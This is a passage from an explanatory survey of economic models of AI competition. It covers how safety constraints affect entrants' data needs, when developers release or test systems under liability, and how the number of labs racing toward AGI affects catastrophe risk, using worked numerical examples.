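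An entrant that labels everything for performance has α = 1, so the last two terms vanish. It can let k rise to the number of its examples, which gives a loss of n^(−ν). The incumbent has to compromise, because a higher k reduces the first term but increases the third. In a talk on the paper, Jagadeesan and colleagues give the same intuition, that a company has to regularise (use a penalty) to avoid overfitting, but doing so makes its data less productive.

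The best compromise makes the two terms about equal. Setting k^(−ν) equal to (1 − α) × L* × k/N and solving for k gives

incumbent's loss ∝ (N / ((1 − α) × L*))^(−ν/(1 + ν)).

With ν = 0.34 the exponent is about −0.25 instead of −0.34, so doubling the data reduces the incumbent's loss by 16 percent instead of 21. Setting this loss equal to the entrant's n^(−ν) gives

entrant's threshold ∝ (N / ((1 − α) × L*))^(1/(1 + ν)),

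and 1/1.34 is about 0.75. When the incumbent doubles its data in this range, the entrant needs only about 68 percent more to keep up.

With α = 0.9, this slowdown begins when N reaches about 870. Before then, the error from unlearned patterns is larger than 0.1, the most that overfitting can add to the loss, so the incumbent learns as fast as if the tenth of its labels that serve safety also served performance. The entrant therefore needs roughly as much data as the incumbent despite its looser safety constraint, a result Jagadeesan and colleagues call perhaps counterintuitive.

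At the other end, from about 7.6 million examples in this case, the unavoidable loss G outweighs everything else. More data still improve the incumbent's performance slightly, by a bounded factor, but the threshold stays where it would be if the incumbent had unlimited data. Under a stricter limit, this happens with less data. With τ = 0.25, the slowdown begins at about 8 units and the threshold stops rising at about 120.

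These results rest on two mathematical shortcuts. First, Jagadeesan and colleagues replace the trained formula's loss, which varies with the random sample of queries, with a fixed approximation from random matrix theory. They do not bound the error this introduces into the power laws. Second, they measure each company's safety violation as if the company had unlimited data and used no penalty, so only α affects it.

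In an appendix to the preprint, Jagadeesan and colleagues let the amount of data and the penalty affect safety too. A company with very little data may then be unable to meet its limit. The result for an incumbent with unlimited data does not change. For finite data, they prove only an upper bound on the entrant's threshold, and only when δ is at most 1. This still supports the main conclusion that the entrant needs far less data than a sufficiently large incumbent. But the bound is loose. For an incumbent that labels 90 percent of its data for performance, the bound's final level is about 95 times as high as the final level in the simpler version.

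### When the entrant has a safety constraint too

So far the entrant could ignore safety altogether. If it has a limit of its own, it must also label some data for safety, and it has its own unavoidable loss. What matters then is the gap between the two companies' attainable losses,

D = incumbent's G − entrant's G.

The incumbent again has unlimited data, so its loss equals its own G. The entrant matches the incumbent once the extra error from its limited data is no larger than D.

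If D is large compared with the overfitting that the entrant's safety labels can cause, the threshold is proportional to D^(−1/ν), as before. Halving D then multiplies the amount of data the entrant needs by 2^2.94, or about 8. If D is smaller, the entrant has to use a stronger penalty and learns more slowly, as the incumbent did in the previous case. The threshold becomes proportional to D^(−(1 + ν)/ν), so halving D multiplies the amount of data needed by 2^3.94, or about 15.

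Suppose that the incumbent's limit is 0.5625, so that it labels 75 percent of its data for performance. This is the strictest limit that the theorem covers. With L* = 1, ν = 0.34 and the hidden constants set to 1, the entrant's need changes as follows:

| Entrant's limit | Share labelled for performance | Gap D | Threshold proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 100% | 0.0625 | 3,500 |
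| 0.81 | 90% | 0.0525 | 11,000 |
| 0.64 | 80% | 0.0225 | 620,000 |
| 0.5776 | 76% | 0.0049 | 300 million |
| 0.5625 | 75% | 0 | No finite amount |

From the first row to the second, the gap shrinks by only a sixth, but the threshold triples, mostly because mixed labels slow learning. After that, most of the increase comes from the shrinking gap. An entrant whose standard is almost as strict as the incumbent's needs much more data than one with no standard, even though it is still less constrained than the incumbent.

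With equal limits, both companies approach the same loss as their data grow. An incumbent with unlimited data has already reached that loss, and no finite amount of data is enough for the entrant to match it. If the incumbent's data are limited, the two companies solve the same problem, so the entrant needs as much data as the incumbent has. In the model, safety makes entry easier only when it constrains the incumbent more than the entrant.

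Jagadeesan and colleagues also describe a third regime, for very small gaps, and suggest that for language models the exponent could rise from 2.94 to 3.94 and then potentially higher. Their formulas rule out a rise above 3.94, because the third regime exists only if δ is above 1. Since γ is positive, 2(1 + γ) is above 2, so a ν of 0.34 must equal the other expression, δ + γ, which makes δ smaller than 0.34. Even when the third regime exists, its exponent is (2 + γ)/(1 + γ), which is always below 2. For language models with ν = 0.34, the factor of about 15 for each halving of D is therefore the steepest the model can produce.

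### Users, survival and lower safety

An entrant that reaches the threshold can match the incumbent's performance, but whether it then wins customers depends on how they choose. Jagadeesan and colleagues simplify this choice by assuming that all users ask the same kinds of question and pick the better performer among companies that stay within their limits. In reality users have different needs, and Jagadeesan and colleagues expect that an entrant could specialise in one group, which would make entry easier still. Users who value safety for its own sake would make entry harder, because the entrant in this model is always the less safe choice.

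The analysis also leaves out prices. An entrant might sell a weaker model at a lower price and so enter the market with less data than the threshold requires. The incumbent could respond with a cheap, weaker model of its own, so the net effect is unclear.

Data are also the only scarce resource in the model. Both companies can fit formulas of unlimited size, so the model cannot show whether an entrant could afford the computing power to use its data. Worries about dominant AI companies' data and computing power prompted the research, but the theorems cover only data.

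A more serious gap is that Jagadeesan and colleagues study whether a company can enter, but not whether it can survive afterward. Their assumption that large companies attract more scrutiny gives a reason to doubt that it can, because an entrant that wins many users will attract more scrutiny too. If the entrant that used 760,000 units of data to match an incumbent with unlimited data and a limit of 0.81 came under the same limit, it would have to label a tenth of its data for safety. With constants again set to 1, its performance loss would rise from 0.01 to about 0.018, while the incumbent's stayed at 0.01. Users who choose on performance alone would return to the incumbent. The entrant would keep its users only if it had another advantage by then, such as lower prices or customers who find it inconvenient to switch.

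The result also depends on treating safety as a second target that pulls every answer away from the first. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect similar results for privacy and for safety on worst-case queries, though they have not modelled either. In their counterexample, safety means performing well for several groups of users, and a single formula can serve all the groups perfectly. An incumbent with unlimited data would find that formula, satisfy any scrutiny without losing performance and keep all its users. They leave open what happens if a company weighs safety against performance instead of meeting a fixed limit.

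The slowdown from mixed labels is a prediction about linear regression, and nobody has confirmed it for language models. Jagadeesan and colleagues chose linear regression because it reproduces the power laws observed in language models trained towards a single aim. They leave the comparison for two competing aims to future work. If large language models kept improving at the same rate despite safety training, the range with an exponent of 0.75 would disappear. The threshold would still eventually stop rising if safety training kept the incumbent's loss from falling below some level, because that result depends only on a conflict between the aims and a tighter safety constraint on the incumbent.

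Jagadeesan and colleagues expect the same mechanism to work on social media, where the European Union's Digital Services Act gives more responsibility to platforms with over 45 million monthly users. They see mixed implications for regulators, because closer scrutiny of dominant companies can bring in competitors, but those competitors enter the market by committing safety violations that would damage the incumbent's reputation.

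The numbers from the first table show how much safety users would give up by switching. An entrant with no constraint gives the pure performance answer, so its safety violation equals L*, which is 1. If the incumbent's limit is 0.81, the entrant's violation is about 23 percent higher. If the limit is 0.25, it is four times as high. Entry takes the least data when the incumbent's limit is strictest, which is also when switching lowers safety the most. The model does not assign a value to users' gains from better performance or to the harm from violations, so it cannot determine whether such an entry leaves society better or worse off.

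## When does a developer release early, and when does it wait?

A developer with enough data to compete must still decide when to put its system on sale. In the two-period model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that releases early may win customers from its rival, while one that waits can learn from the rival's release as well as from its own tests. Competition can therefore make firms release too early or too late, even by the standard of their own joint profit. (The letters λ, β, δ, k and D have new meanings in this model.)

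### One firm with an imperfect test

Suppose first that there is only one firm. Its system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns 1 in each period. An unsafe one causes an accident as soon as the firm releases it, and the firm pays liability L. The accident reveals the problem, so the firm withdraws the system and pays only once. Second-period amounts count δ times as much as first-period ones. Releasing immediately is then worth

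(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL.

The firm can instead spend the first period testing. The test never condemns a safe system, and it detects an unsafe one with probability β. If the firm releases only after a clean result, it expects

δ × [(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L].

Comparing these values with each other and with zero gives three cut-offs:

- Releasing now beats never releasing if λ < (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L).
- Testing first beats never releasing if λ < 1/(1 + (1 − β)L).
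- Releasing now beats testing first if λ < 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L).

With L = 2, β = 0.8 and equal weight on both periods (δ = 1), the cut-offs are 50, 71 and 38 percent. The firm releases immediately if the chance that its system is unsafe is below 38 percent, tests first if it is between 38 and 71 percent, and abandons the system if it is above 71 percent.

The firm may release early even if it expects to lose money in the first period. At λ = 0.35, that period brings in 0.65 on average and costs 0.70. But release shows for certain whether the system is safe, while the test misses a fifth of unsafe systems. Over both periods, immediate release is worth 0.60, compared with 0.51 for testing first.

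A test is not worth waiting for if β is below δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.5 here. With β = 0.4, for example, the firm releases immediately if λ is below 50 percent and gives up otherwise.

These results depend on the firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system. If it could not, and had to pay L again in the second period, the cut-off for immediate release would fall from 38 to 22 percent. The model is therefore better suited to failures that a company can stop by switching a system off than to harm that continues afterwards.

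### How much should the firm pay for an accident?

Society gains 1 + C from a safe system in each period, where C is the benefit to consumers beyond what the firm earns. It loses D from an accident. For society, immediate release is worth

(1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD.

Dividing this by 1 + C gives the firm's own formula with D/(1 + C) in place of L. The same is true of the formula for testing first. The firm therefore makes the choice that is best for society, whatever the value of λ, if

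L = D/(1 + C).

For example, if an accident does harm of 10 and consumers gain 4 from a safe system, the right liability is 2. A firm that had to pay the full 10 would be too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only a fifth of the benefit. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, it would abandon any system with more than a 33 percent chance of being unsafe, although testing would be socially worthwhile up to a 71 percent chance.

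Some proposals would set liability higher than this formula does. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, L would equal D, but the formula gives that result only when C is zero.

In practice, a company may be unable to pay even the lower amount. If the firm in the example had assets of 1, its effective liability would be 1, and it would release immediately at any risk up to 56 percent, compared with a threshold of 38 percent for society. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make the other firms in an industry cover what the responsible firm cannot pay, with riskier firms paying more. Each firm would then have a reason to reduce its own risk and to worry about its rivals' accidents.

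### Adding a rival

Choi and colleagues next add a second, identical firm. The two systems may share flaws, because developers use similar methods and often adapt the same underlying models. The parameter ρ measures this correlation. If ρ is 0, the risks are independent, and if ρ is 1, the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The probabilities are:

- both safe: (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)
- only the first firm's system safe: λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ), and the same for the second firm
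- both unsafe: λ² + ρλ(1 − λ).

Two firms selling in the same period normally split the market equally, so each earns half the single-firm profit if its system is safe and pays half the liability if it is not. If one firm releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market, between 1/2 and 1, when the other enters. If one system fails and the other is safe, the firm with the safe system has the whole market in the second period.

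Choi and colleagues give several reasons why k might be large. An early release brings in user data that improve the product, customers find it hard to switch, and a laboratory with better models can use them to speed up its research. Buyers may also prefer a system that has already proved safe in use. A commentary in Lawfare argues that the advantage of releasing early is weak, because AI products show few of the network effects that protect a market leader.

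Two differences in profit determine what each firm does:

incentive to pre-empt = profit from releasing early alone − profit when both wait

fear of missing out = profit when both release early − profit from waiting while the rival releases.

If the fear of missing out and the incentive to pre-empt are both positive, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If both are negative, each waits. If only the fear of missing out is positive, each firm does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both release early and one where both wait. If only the incentive to pre-empt is positive, one firm releases early and the other waits.

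### A race to the bottom with perfect tests

Suppose the test always detects an unsafe system, λ is 0.4, L is 2 and both periods count equally. Releasing early then yields 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 in the first period and reveals nothing that the test would not. The firms' joint profit is therefore highest if both wait.

Take k = 0.9 and ρ = 0. Both systems are safe with probability 0.36, and only the first firm's is safe with probability 0.24. The first firm's expected profits are:

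- Both wait: 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.42.
- It releases alone: −0.2 + 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.24 = 0.364.
- It waits while the rival releases: 0.36 × 0.1 + 0.24 = 0.276.
- Both release: −0.1 + 0.42 = 0.32.

The table compares this case with a weaker first-mover advantage and with perfectly correlated risks.

| Profit of one firm | k = 0.6, ρ = 0 | k = 0.9, ρ = 0 | k = 0.9, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.300 |
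| It releases alone | 0.256 | 0.364 | 0.340 |
| It waits, rival releases | 0.384 | 0.276 | 0.060 |
| Both release | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.200 |
| **Incentive to pre-empt** | −0.164 | −0.056 | 0.040 |
| **Fear of missing out** | −0.064 | 0.044 | 0.140 |
| **Equilibrium** | Both wait | Both wait, or both release | Both release |

With k = 0.6, a firm that releases first wins too few customers to justify the loss. With k = 0.9 and independent risks, the firms are in a coordination game. Choi and colleagues call the equilibrium in which both release a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. With k = 0.9 and perfectly correlated risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms release.

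Correlation matters because a first mover gains from its larger market share only if the rival's system is also safe. If the rival's system is unsafe, the test keeps it off the market and the firm sells to everyone anyway. The gain from going first is

δ × probability that both systems are safe × (k − 1/2),

and raising ρ from 0 to 1 raises the probability in this formula from 0.36 to 0.6. At k = 0.9, early release becomes each firm's best choice regardless of the other once ρ exceeds about 0.58. With independent risks, no value of k below 1 is high enough to have that effect.

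The race also depends on the assumption that two firms share the liability if they release together. That is reasonable for harm that grows with the number of customers. But suppose the developer of an unsafe system bears the full liability of 2 regardless of its market share. In the last column, each firm would then get −0.20 if both released, while a firm that waited while its rival released would still earn 0.06. One firm would release and the other would wait, so there would be no race to the bottom.

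### Waiting for the rival to go first

An imperfect test gives firms a reason to learn from each other. If ρ is 1, one release shows whether both systems are safe, and the firm that waited gets this information for free. With β = 0.8, k = 0.6, λ = 0.42 and L = 2, a firm earns:

| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm releases early** | 0.160 | 0.088 |
| **Firm waits** | 0.232 | 0.139 |

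Waiting earns a firm more in both columns, so neither releases early. Their joint profit would be higher if at least one did (0.32, compared with 0.278 when both wait). This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but now the firms release too late. If only one firm releases early, it expects to lose 0.26 in the first period and to gain 0.58 × 0.6 = 0.348 in the second. Its rival loses nothing in the first period and expects to gain 0.58 × 0.4 = 0.232 in the second.

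With these values of β, k and L, three cut-offs describe what happens as the risk rises:

- Below λ = 0.375, both firms release early.
- From 0.375 to 0.401, only one does, and the other learns from it. Joint profit is as high as if both had released.
- From 0.401 to 0.439, neither does, although joint profit would be higher if one did.
- Above 0.439, neither does, and waiting maximises joint profit.

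A stronger first-mover advantage can correct this delay. If k were 0.9, both firms would release at λ = 0.42, as maximizing joint profit requires. But the same advantage would cause a race to the bottom at somewhat higher risks, from 0.439 to 0.474. Above about 0.461, the race would occur only if each firm expected the other to release.

The delay also depends on the firms keeping their test results private. If both systems are unsafe, the chance that at least one test misses the problem is 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. If the firms shared their results and released only when neither test found a problem, they would release unsafe systems only 4 percent of the time, when both tests miss the problem. Waiting would then earn each firm 0.273, more than early release, and going first would no longer give the higher joint profit.

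When ρ is below 1, a rival's failure suggests but does not prove that a firm's own system is unsafe. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.8, a clean test lowers the chance that the firm's system is unsafe to 12 percent. If the rival's system then fails, that chance rises to 32 percent when ρ is 0.5 and to 39 percent when ρ is 0.6. With L = 2, release is profitable only when the chance is below 33 percent, so the firm still releases when ρ is 0.5 but stays out of the market when ρ is 0.6. A firm that would release despite a rival's failure has no reason to wait for that information, and a rival's early release makes it more eager to release too.

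Firms can also wait because a rival's failure would remove a competitor. Even when ρ is 0 and that failure would give no information about a firm's own system, the firm may prefer to wait and take over the market if the first-mover advantage is weak and the rival will probably fail.

When firms have nothing to learn from a rival, they usually err by releasing too early. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026), a preliminary paper, models firms that can release at any time while their systems steadily become better and safer. If a system's value after t years is 1 − e^(−0.5t) and firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year, a firm without competition would release after 3.6 years. With two competing firms, the first release comes after 1.1 years if the first mover gets 60 percent of the market, and after about seven weeks if it gets 90 percent. Qi concludes that both firms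 release on this first date, but the paper's profit formulas imply that the second would earn more by waiting until 3.6 years and accepting a smaller share.

Qi divides the resulting welfare loss into two parts. One arises because firms ignore the harm to society, as even a firm without rivals would. The other comes from the rush to be first.

### How the outcome changes with risk

Choi and colleagues also study the general case, with imperfect tests and partly correlated risks. To keep it manageable they set L and δ to 1, and where there are two equilibria they assume that firms settle on the more profitable one. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, competition causes different problems:

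1. Below 50 percent, early release is profitable on average even in the first period. Both firms release, which also maximises their joint profit.
2. At somewhat higher risks, a race to the bottom can occur.
3. At higher risks still, too few firms may release early.
4. Above about 73 percent, both firms wait, which is again best for joint profit.

The boundary between the second and third ranges is λ = 2k/(1 + 2k), so it depends on the first-mover advantage.

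| First mover's share k | Race to the bottom possible | Too little early release possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50–55% | 55–73% |
| 0.75 | 50–60% | 60–73% |
| 0.9 | 50–64% | 64–73% |

These ranges show where each problem can occur, but whether it does also depends on β and ρ. If firms do not always coordinate on the more profitable equilibrium, fear of missing out can also cause a race to the bottom in the range where there can be too little early release. Choi and colleagues find that including such cases makes races to the bottom considerably more common.

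Higher correlation makes a race to the bottom more likely at the lower risks, but at the higher risks it generally makes excessive waiting more likely, because a developer learns more from a rival's release.

As tests improve, waiting can become the more profitable choice for the two firms jointly before it becomes an equilibrium. Suppose that ρ is 1, k is 0.9, λ is 0.45, L is 2 and both periods count equally. If the test detects less than about 78 percent of unsafe systems, both firms release early, and this maximises their joint profit. Between 78 and 84 percent, joint profit is highest if both wait, but each still releases early to avoid losing customers. Above 84 percent, both waiting becomes an equilibrium, but both releasing early remains one too.

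### Joint profit and welfare

So far, "too early" and "too late" have meant too early or too late for the firms' joint profit. Under the welfare benchmark, an early release by exactly one firm is never better than an early release by both. Two firms sharing a market cause the same expected harm in the first period as one firm serving all of it, and the second release may reveal something new. The planner therefore compares only two options, both firms releasing early and both waiting.

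If L equals D/(1 + C), welfare is (1 + C) times joint profit, so the two benchmarks favor the same outcome. If D is larger, they can disagree. Suppose that C is 4 in the free-riding example, where L is 2. At D = 10, L equals D/(1 + C), and welfare is higher if both firms release early (1.60) than if both wait (1.39). At D = 15, welfare is higher if both wait (0.63) than if both release early (−0.50). The firms' reluctance to go first reduces their joint profit in both cases, but at D = 15 it raises welfare.

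Choi and colleagues show that this holds generally when the periods count equally. If D is large enough, welfare is higher when both firms wait, so a race to the bottom measured by joint profit is also one measured by welfare. The result can reverse if the second period counts for much more than the first, because early accidents reveal unsafe systems before the second period begins, while waiting postpones some accidents until then.

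Setting liability L at D/(1 + C) makes joint profit a good guide to welfare, but it does not stop firms from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma with perfect tests, this formula gives a liability of 2 when D is 10 and C is 4, yet both firms release early and welfare is 2 instead of 3. Liability above 2.7 would make each firm wait whatever the other did, but a court or regulator would have to know the first-mover advantage and the correlation between the systems, as well as the harm, to find that threshold. If tests were imperfect, the higher liability could also discourage socially beneficial releases in the second period.

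Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first-mover advantage and the correlation directly. They propose public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and better access to computing power and data for academic researchers. Supporting open-weight models could have mixed effects, because risks would become more correlated if many developers built on the same model. Choi and colleagues also see a case for regulating releases according to risk, especially where fear of missing out drives the race.

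### When competition lowers profits

In the main model, competition divides the market but leaves profit per customer unchanged. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues let profit per customer fall from 1 to 1 − Δ whenever two firms compete, while consumers gain more than the firms lose. They consider small values of Δ, again with L and δ equal to 1.

Lower profits weaken both incentives to release early, but Choi and colleagues find that they weaken the joint case for early release faster than the incentive to pre-empt. In part of the range where races to the bottom are possible, lower profits therefore widen the set of conditions in which both firms release early even though waiting would increase their joint profit. The effect on excessive waiting is mixed.

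A wider range of races does not mean that lower profits encourage a race in every case. Consider again the example with perfect tests, k = 0.9 and ρ = 1:

| Fall in profit per customer | Incentive to pre-empt | Fear of missing out | Change in joint profit if both release early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.140 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.086 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.008 | 0.032 | −0.32 |

As profits fall, racing costs the firms more, but releasing first also becomes less attractive. If profits fall by 20 percent, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, and it is again an equilibrium for both firms to wait.

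### Optimistic developers and private bad news

Choi and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on λ. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a single developer that may be more optimistic than the regulator. The developer can release its system to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users, and a larger test is more likely to reveal harm.

If the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs, making the developer pay for all the harm to others leads to the best outcome. This is consistent with the formula L = D/(1 + C). In this model, the developer charges users everything the system is worth to them, so C is zero and L = D.

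Liability deters too little when developers are optimistic. Suppose that the right liability is 2, but a developer thinks its system is only half as likely to be unsafe as the regulator does. If the developer were deciding on a single release without testing, liability would have to rise to 5 to make it stop at the regulator's cut-off of 33 percent. No liability would deter a developer that saw no risk. The regulator cannot fix this by asking developers what they believe and adjusting a tax to match, because developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Limits on how much a developer can pay weaken liability further. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour mandatory testing, followed by a regulator's decision on wider release.

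They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting access to learn about risks. A restricted release can also protect people directly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that gives defenders access before attackers can use the same system. The best length for this head start balances the extra protection against the drawbacks of delaying the full release.

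In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) ask whether firms should have to publish bad news. In their model, several firms consider the same project, so their risks are perfectly correlated, and only the first to invest can earn anything. Each firm may privately discover that the project is bad. If firms keep these discoveries secret, a firm that is first to invest has reason to worry that its rivals have already given up. This winner's curse makes firms wait longer before investing.

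Publishing bad news removes the winner's curse, but firms respond by investing sooner. If the firms are identical, these effects cancel, and each firm expects zero profit whether or not they publish bad news. For example, suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, a good one pays 1, and investing costs 0.7. If the project is bad, some firm will still invest in it 43 percent of the time, regardless of how many firms compete or how much they disclose.

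Disclosure still affects when firms invest. If a failure is worse for society than for the firms, society benefits from the delay that secrecy causes. Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that when rivals differ in how much they disclose, requiring more disclosure from all firms can lower welfare if competition is severe. The requirement is more likely to raise welfare when firms that come second get more of the reward.

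## Does a larger number of developers make the race less safe?

In Choi and colleagues' release game, a developer that releases an unsafe system can lose the whole market to a careful rival. A catastrophe that harms every developer gives no rival this advantage. Most models of such catastrophes predict that having more developers leads to more risk-taking, but the size of the effect, and whether anyone races at all, depend on what a firm can achieve by holding back.

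An invented example shows the basic mechanism. Each of n firms divides one unit of resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts a share x into speed wins with a probability proportional to x, and its system is then safe with probability 1 − x. Only a safe winner gets the prize. A firm that chooses y while its rivals choose x therefore gets the prize with probability

y/(y + (n − 1)x) × (1 − y).

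When the firms are level, raising y by 1 percent raises a firm's chance of winning by 1 − 1/n percent. With more rivals, more of the prize is in other hands, so there is more to take. The same increase lowers the chance that the firm's system is safe by x/(1 − x) percent. In equilibrium these effects are equal, which gives

x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

The winner's system fails with probability x, so the risk is 33 percent with two firms, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five, and it approaches 50 percent as the number of firms grows. If every firm halved its x, the risk would halve and each firm would have the same chance of winning, but no firm gains by doing this alone.

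Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that developers in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model choose only once, so they cannot watch each other and adjust. Newer models add market structure, timing and observation.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. This fragmentation moves resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

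They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, though firms still race. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk once AGI arrives reverses at that number. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to spend on both speed and safety.

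An extension of the invented example has the same pattern. Let the prize be 10, and let a catastrophe cost every firm 30, whoever causes it. Let firms also discount later payoffs, and let spending on speed determine how soon AGI arrives. Winning is now worth 10(1 − x) − 30x, or 10 − 40x, to a firm. A little more speed gives it an extra chance of winning at once, but also makes its own system riskier, which costs a further 40x. And when AGI arrives, the firm gives up U, the payoff it could expect if the race continued. In equilibrium,

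10 − 80x = U.

If resources are very scarce, AGI is so distant that U is close to zero and x is 12.5 percent. More resources bring all the outcomes closer, which makes a positive U larger and a negative U more negative. Firms that expect a gain become more careful, while firms that expect a loss try harder to win before a rival does.

| Number of firms | Risk with very scarce resources | Risk with abundant resources | Each firm's expected payoff with abundant resources |
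|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 11.1% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.3% | −1.4 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 16.7% | −3.3 |

The critical number of firms in this example is 2 + 10/30, or about 2.3, so extra resources lower the risk when there are two firms and raise it when there are three. That value is specific to the example, in which risk depends on the share of resources that goes to speed. If the absolute amount of safety work mattered too, extra resources would do more good. Even when there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources bring the dangerous moment forward, which leaves less time for conditions outside the firms to improve.

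### Laboratories that bring their own computing power

A new competitor may also bring its own money and chips. In Gan's model, each laboratory has its own computing power and chooses how much to use for making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field.

Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. For N laboratories, this hurdle is

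N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. Each laboratory counts only 1/N of the danger it adds, so N multiplies its private reasons for speed. A common rule for all laboratories would have a hurdle of only r, because moving together leaves everyone's odds unchanged.

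| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that three laboratories use half of their computing power for research. If the danger with three racing laboratories is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

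The table also assumes that an extra laboratory adds no danger if all of them keep the same research share. If each laboratory instead brings a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle is 7.5 percent for two laboratories, peaks at about 8.3 percent for three and returns to 7.5 percent for five. A laboratory in a crowded field may then slow down, because its share of the danger no longer shrinks and it has less to gain from the contest. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five, but this numerical result has not been proved in general.

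### Racing for a prize with a negative expected value

Why would anyone take part in a race that they expect to make them worse off? Suppose that two firms can race or abstain, the prize is 10, a catastrophe costs everyone 30, and whichever firm wins causes a catastrophe with probability 30 percent. A firm's expected payoffs are:

- It races against a racer: 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −5.5.
- It abstains while the other races: −0.3 × 30 = −9.
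- It races alone: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2.
- Both abstain: 0.

Neither firm would race alone, but once one races, the other faces the danger anyway and does better by racing too, since it then has a chance at the prize. Dziuda gives this explanation in the Harris School of Public Policy's article, which applies it to company leaders who warn about advanced AI while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely want regulation, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

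Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this reasoning into a general result. Two players decide whether to deploy AGI first. The system is worth V and works safely with probability π, deployment costs I, and a catastrophe costs each player D. If the second player gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

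The catastrophe term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

With π = 0.7, D = 30, I = 1 and S = 0, players deploy once V reaches 1.4, although the leader expects a loss until V reaches 14.3. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D doubles, the lower limit stays at 1.4 and the upper limit rises to 27.1. A worse catastrophe therefore widens this region without delaying deployment.

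Distrust can make players deploy even earlier. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first appears to reduce its expected loss from a catastrophe by 0.1 × 30 = 3. This exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the player would deploy even a system with no economic value. Greater fear of a catastrophe strengthens this incentive.

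Tan considers two remedies. The first is a liability that falls only on the leader, so it does not cancel out. A liability of 2D, or 60 in the example, delays deployment until the value is high enough that a planner who counts both players' losses would deploy. At that point, the leader still expects to lose 9, but it would expect to lose the same amount by following. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and considers the formula more useful for severe accidents that society survives. The second remedy is to share the prize with the follower, who would need to receive about 47 percent of the value in the example to produce the same delay.

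Tan argues that the result holds for any number of players because D appears in every player's payoff. If so, two developers are enough to remove the deterrent, and merging five developers into two would not restore it.

The argument assumes that abstaining does nothing to reduce the danger. If each racer instead has an independent 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two racers avoid one only 49 percent of the time, and racing against a racer yields 0.49 × 5 − 0.51 × 30 = −12.85. That is worse than the −9 from abstaining, so a firm should stay out whatever its rival does. The same reversal appears in the discussion under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, for cases where a losing developer's AI can also cause disaster.

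With these stakes, the nth racer gains from joining only if the risk per racer is below 1/(3n + 1). That threshold is 14 percent for a second racer, 10 percent for a third and 6 percent for a fifth. Shared danger therefore limits the number of racers if each racer adds to it, but not if the danger comes only from the winner and is the same whoever wins.

### When firms can watch each other and hold back

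At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how far two firms would go if each could see when the other stopped.

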